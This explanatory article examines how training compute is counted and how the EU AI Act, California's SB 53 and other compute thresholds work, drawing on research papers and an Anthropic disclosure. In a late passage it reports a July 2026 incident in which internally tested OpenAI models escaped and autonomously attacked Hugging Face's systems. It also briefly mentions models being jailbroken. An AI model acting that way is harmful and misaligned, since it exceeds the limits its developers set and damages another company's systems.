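The main disagreement is over private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate it, because a developer can store the data and use it to train any model, much like text that people wrote. This would treat companies that generate data the same as companies that buy it, and developers could no longer lower their total by publishing the data. In the distillation example, the student would count as 6 × 10^23 FLOP whether or not the teacher's text was public. But as they acknowledge, recital 111 explicitly includes synthetic data generation, so their principle is hard to reconcile with the Act.

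Their guidance is also ambiguous about whether discarded attempts count. Attempts in reinforcement learning depend on the model's current state, which is a reason to count them, but the guidance excludes outputs that never enter a gradient calculation. Without discarded attempts, the hypothetical reinforcement learning run comes to 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's total.

The two approaches also differ on combined models. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest contribution, 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission includes the compute behind all the combined weights, 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues reason that combining models mostly draws on abilities the models already have, though they concede that developers could use their rule to hide compute.

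SB 53 leaves most of these cases open. It specifies what the total "shall include", which may not be a complete list, and it does not mention synthetic data or distillation. It counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't lower the total by switching to integer arithmetic.

A regulator could also count much more than the final run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines AI development to include curating data, testing systems and building the software around a model, as well as training. It treats companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so they cannot avoid a threshold by dividing the work. A broad definition makes it harder to exclude useful work by relabelling it as a failed experiment or an evaluation. But it also counts tests for dangerous behaviour towards a model's total, which gives developers a reason to test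 less. 6ND would be of little use for estimating such a total.

### Computation after release

Running a model takes a third as many FLOP per token as training it, so the total compute for running it overtakes its training compute once it has read or written three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. Compute from this use does not count as training compute.

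The training count also stays the same when a model uses more computation on each question. Each token it generates takes another forward pass, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can build on them and correct its mistakes before answering. Developers and users can also generate many answers and choose the best. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses 3.7 × 10^13 FLOP to generate a 500-token answer. Fifty attempts of 20,000 tokens each take 7.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 2,000 times as much.

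Extra computation at run time can partly replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that adding run-time computation is often more efficient than further reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough of it. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that it could not otherwise solve with any amount of run-time computation.

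The argument for counting run-time computation is that a model's capability depends on it. A threshold based only on training computation applies equally to a model that answers immediately and one that reasons for an hour, so a developer could stay below it by training a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Erben and colleagues nevertheless leave run-time computation out of thresholds for developers, because they expect the companies and people who use the model to choose the run-time techniques. That reasoning is weaker for models whose developers train them to reason at length. For example, according to Digital Applied, Cursor designed Composer 1.5 to adjust the depth of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

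Deciding what to count is difficult, however. Total computation across all users mostly measures a model's popularity. Computation per question is closer to what matters for capability, but it has no natural maximum, because a user can always run more attempts. A developer also can't know either number before release, when it has to compare the model with the threshold. A regulator could instead test models with a fixed amount of computation per question, but that would measure performance and would not produce an amount of computation to add to 6ND.

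Run-time computation can count as training computation if a developer trains a model on the output. Suppose a developer trains its next model on reasoning that its current model produced for customers. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data appears to include the forward passes that produced that reasoning. But recital 111 covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities, and the developer ran those passes to serve customers. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict.

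## What the legal thresholds do and how well they work

Laws and official guidelines in Europe and the United States use compute thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Dividing each threshold by six and then by 15 trillion tokens, about the amount Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, gives the number of parameters a dense model would need to reach it.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Dense model on 15 trillion tokens | H100 chip-hours | Rent | Main legal effect |
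|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1.1 billion parameters | 70,000 | $140,000 | Indicates a general-purpose model in the EU |
| 10^25 | 111 billion parameters | 7 million | $14 million | Creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities in the EU |
| 10^26 | 1.1 trillion parameters | 70 million | $140 million | Brings developers under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |

The chip-hours are based on an assumed 40 per cent utilisation, and the rent on an assumed $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek used to calculate the cost of V3. Other combinations of parameters and tokens give the same totals. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP would train 289 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens.

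### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act has no specific test for this, so the European Commission uses an indicative one. A model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose compute because it combines the number of parameters and training examples into one number, so one threshold can cover both.

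The Commission set the threshold by looking at models with about a billion parameters, the size mentioned in a recital of the Act. It lists eight such models and used 6ND to estimate the training compute of six. Its draft guidelines had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

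GPT-3 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B both exceed 10^23 FLOP. Their providers would have to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that only transcribes speech would not qualify, even with 10^24 FLOP of training, because its range of tasks is too narrow. An unusually versatile model can qualify even if it is below the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, which helps because 6ND is least accurate for small models.

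### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An open-source model also loses its exemptions from some of the ordinary duties.

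A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, so a notification may be due before the model exists. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the model's compute, even after release, because later training by the same provider counts toward the model's total.

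The provider can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model is well behind the most advanced models. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safety measures, because the Commission considers that a capable model still poses systemic risks even with good safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

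With a permitted error of 30 per cent, a developer could report 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission asks for two significant figures in notifications, but the second digit carries little information, because the actual compute behind a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25. The margin matters for models near the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP using 6ND. It does not matter for Llama 3.1 405B, which took almost four times the threshold.

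### When a modified model gets a new provider

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If both companies train every parameter of a dense model, 6N cancels out and the comparison depends only on the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier could train on up to 5.2 trillion without becoming a provider. If it froze the original weights and trained small matrices added throughout the network, each token would take about four FLOP per parameter instead of six, and the limit would rise to about 7.8 trillion tokens.

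A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train. The Commission then substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

The rule would probably make Cursor a provider of Composer 1.5, since post-training reportedly took more compute than pre-training the base model. But companies that use the same amount of compute can have different obligations. A third of Llama's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without becoming a provider under this rule. A company that used the same amount to train a new model would have to notify the Commission.

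### The American threshold

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report on models trained with more compute than that. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares California, New York and Illinois, reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

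SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and report to the state on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Catastrophic risks include the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The attorney general can seek civil penalties.

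California, unlike the EU, cannot designate a model that falls below its compute threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier model under SB 53, however well it performs. The state can correct this only by changing the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, notes that California's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether to update the definitions.

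### The argument for thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for thresholds in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They reason that regulators need to choose which models to examine before those models can do harm, and that training compute helps because it can be measured early and rises with both capability and cost. They conclude that it is a suitable first filter but should not be used to decide which safety measures a model needs. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, disputed much of this reasoning two months later in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

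Early measurement is the easiest part of the case for compute thresholds to defend, because developers choose the parameter and token counts before training. Hooker objects that total FLOP is hard to define when developers improve models after pre-training or let them use more compute at run time, and her point matters more now that reinforcement learning has grown. Still, no one can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, which is why Erben and colleagues consider compute the best proxy available before release.

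A developer's figure is hard to check because outsiders often know neither N nor D. With the hardware method, which Erben and colleagues prefer for regulation, a cloud company could confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long.

The link between compute and capability is weaker. Scaling laws forecast how well a model predicts text, but Hooker points out that better text prediction does not reliably translate into particular abilities. Better data and training methods also let small models beat larger ones. She gives the example of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, so 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama, about a fifth as much.

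Heim and Koessler accept that the correlation is imperfect and that more efficient training weakens it over time. Their argument depends only on a rough ranking of models trained at about the same time. Hooker's example compares models released seven months apart, so it is better evidence that fixed thresholds become outdated quickly than that compute is useless for ranking. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two years later.

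Risk depends on how easily a model can be hijacked or jailbroken (made to ignore its safety training) as well as on its capability, and a compute count doesn't measure these weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment observed in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models.

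Heim and Koessler value compute's link with cost because it directs regulation at companies that can afford to comply. At the prices assumed above, 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million, which excludes nearly every university and small company, but 10^25 costs only $14 million. Both costs fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches poorer developers. California's revenue test addresses this.

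Whether compute is good enough as a first filter depends on what happens to the models it misclassifies. In the EU, a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model that the threshold misses, so a rough proxy is acceptable if the Commission has enough staff to examine models below the threshold. California depends much more on the threshold classifying models correctly.

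### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. If there were 200 models above the 10^25 threshold, they could hardly all be among "the most advanced". The Commission says this phrase does not refer to a fixed level of capability, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission adopts a legal act to change it.

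Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They expected 14 to 16 models each year through 2028 to come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Hooker likewise recommends thresholds that adjust over time. But a moving threshold still selects the developers that use the most compute, and these may not have the most capable models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

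Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2020 scaling paper with Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. The models below 10^26 FLOP included some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had expected.

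*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification on Twitter, says the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A total for pre-training alone could have left out most of the compute. It is less clear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, so it may not match the EU's cumulative total.

"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. He had previously estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, based on 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. After the disclosure he lowered his guesses to 450 billion and 60, which by 6ND give 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old estimate. The estimate changed only because he revised his guesses for N and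 D, which Anthropic does not disclose.

The New York Times estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, models that advanced the frontier in the same year differed in training compute by a factor of about ten or more, which is as large as the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. The comparison is rough, because it compares a newspaper's estimate with a developer's upper limit and the models are not equally capable. But it supports Hooker's objection better than her own example does, because the models come from the same year.

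McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. He was probably referring to the July 2026 attack described in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hugging Face detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried it out during internal testing. If he meant that attack, his claim implies that models trained with less compute than SB 53's threshold for a frontier model were able to attack another company without human direction.

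The disclosure also affects proposals to enforce international agreements by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that if leading models need so little compute, secret projects could catch up without using a monitored data centre. Nesov replies that this depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that would occupy 10,000 H100s for almost ten months.

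### Proposals to move the thresholds

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. The proposals move in opposite directions because they are intended for different purposes.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close scrutiny. The EU's presumption applies to providers of any size, so keeping the threshold at 10^25 would cover more and more companies whose models are well behind the leaders. Anthropic wants to cover capable models that take relatively little compute to train. Its proposal applies only to large developers, so lowering the threshold would not impose the same duties on small companies.

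Anthropic's disclosure weakens the case for a 10^26 FLOP threshold in the EU, even by Erben and colleagues' own criteria. The presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, so the Commission would have to identify and designate those models individually. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would have the same problem, because the figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra would put the threshold just below 10^26. Erben and colleagues wrote before this evidence was available, and they acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

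Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 would cover more Claude models. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would still fall just below 10^25 if its developer used 6ND to estimate compute.

Developers have also begun to discuss measures other than compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms that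 a compute count misses. But it does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan considers it more useful for research than as a basis for limits.

McCandlish wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research, as well as the size of individual training runs. California may move in this direction. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to limit the use of AI to design its successors.
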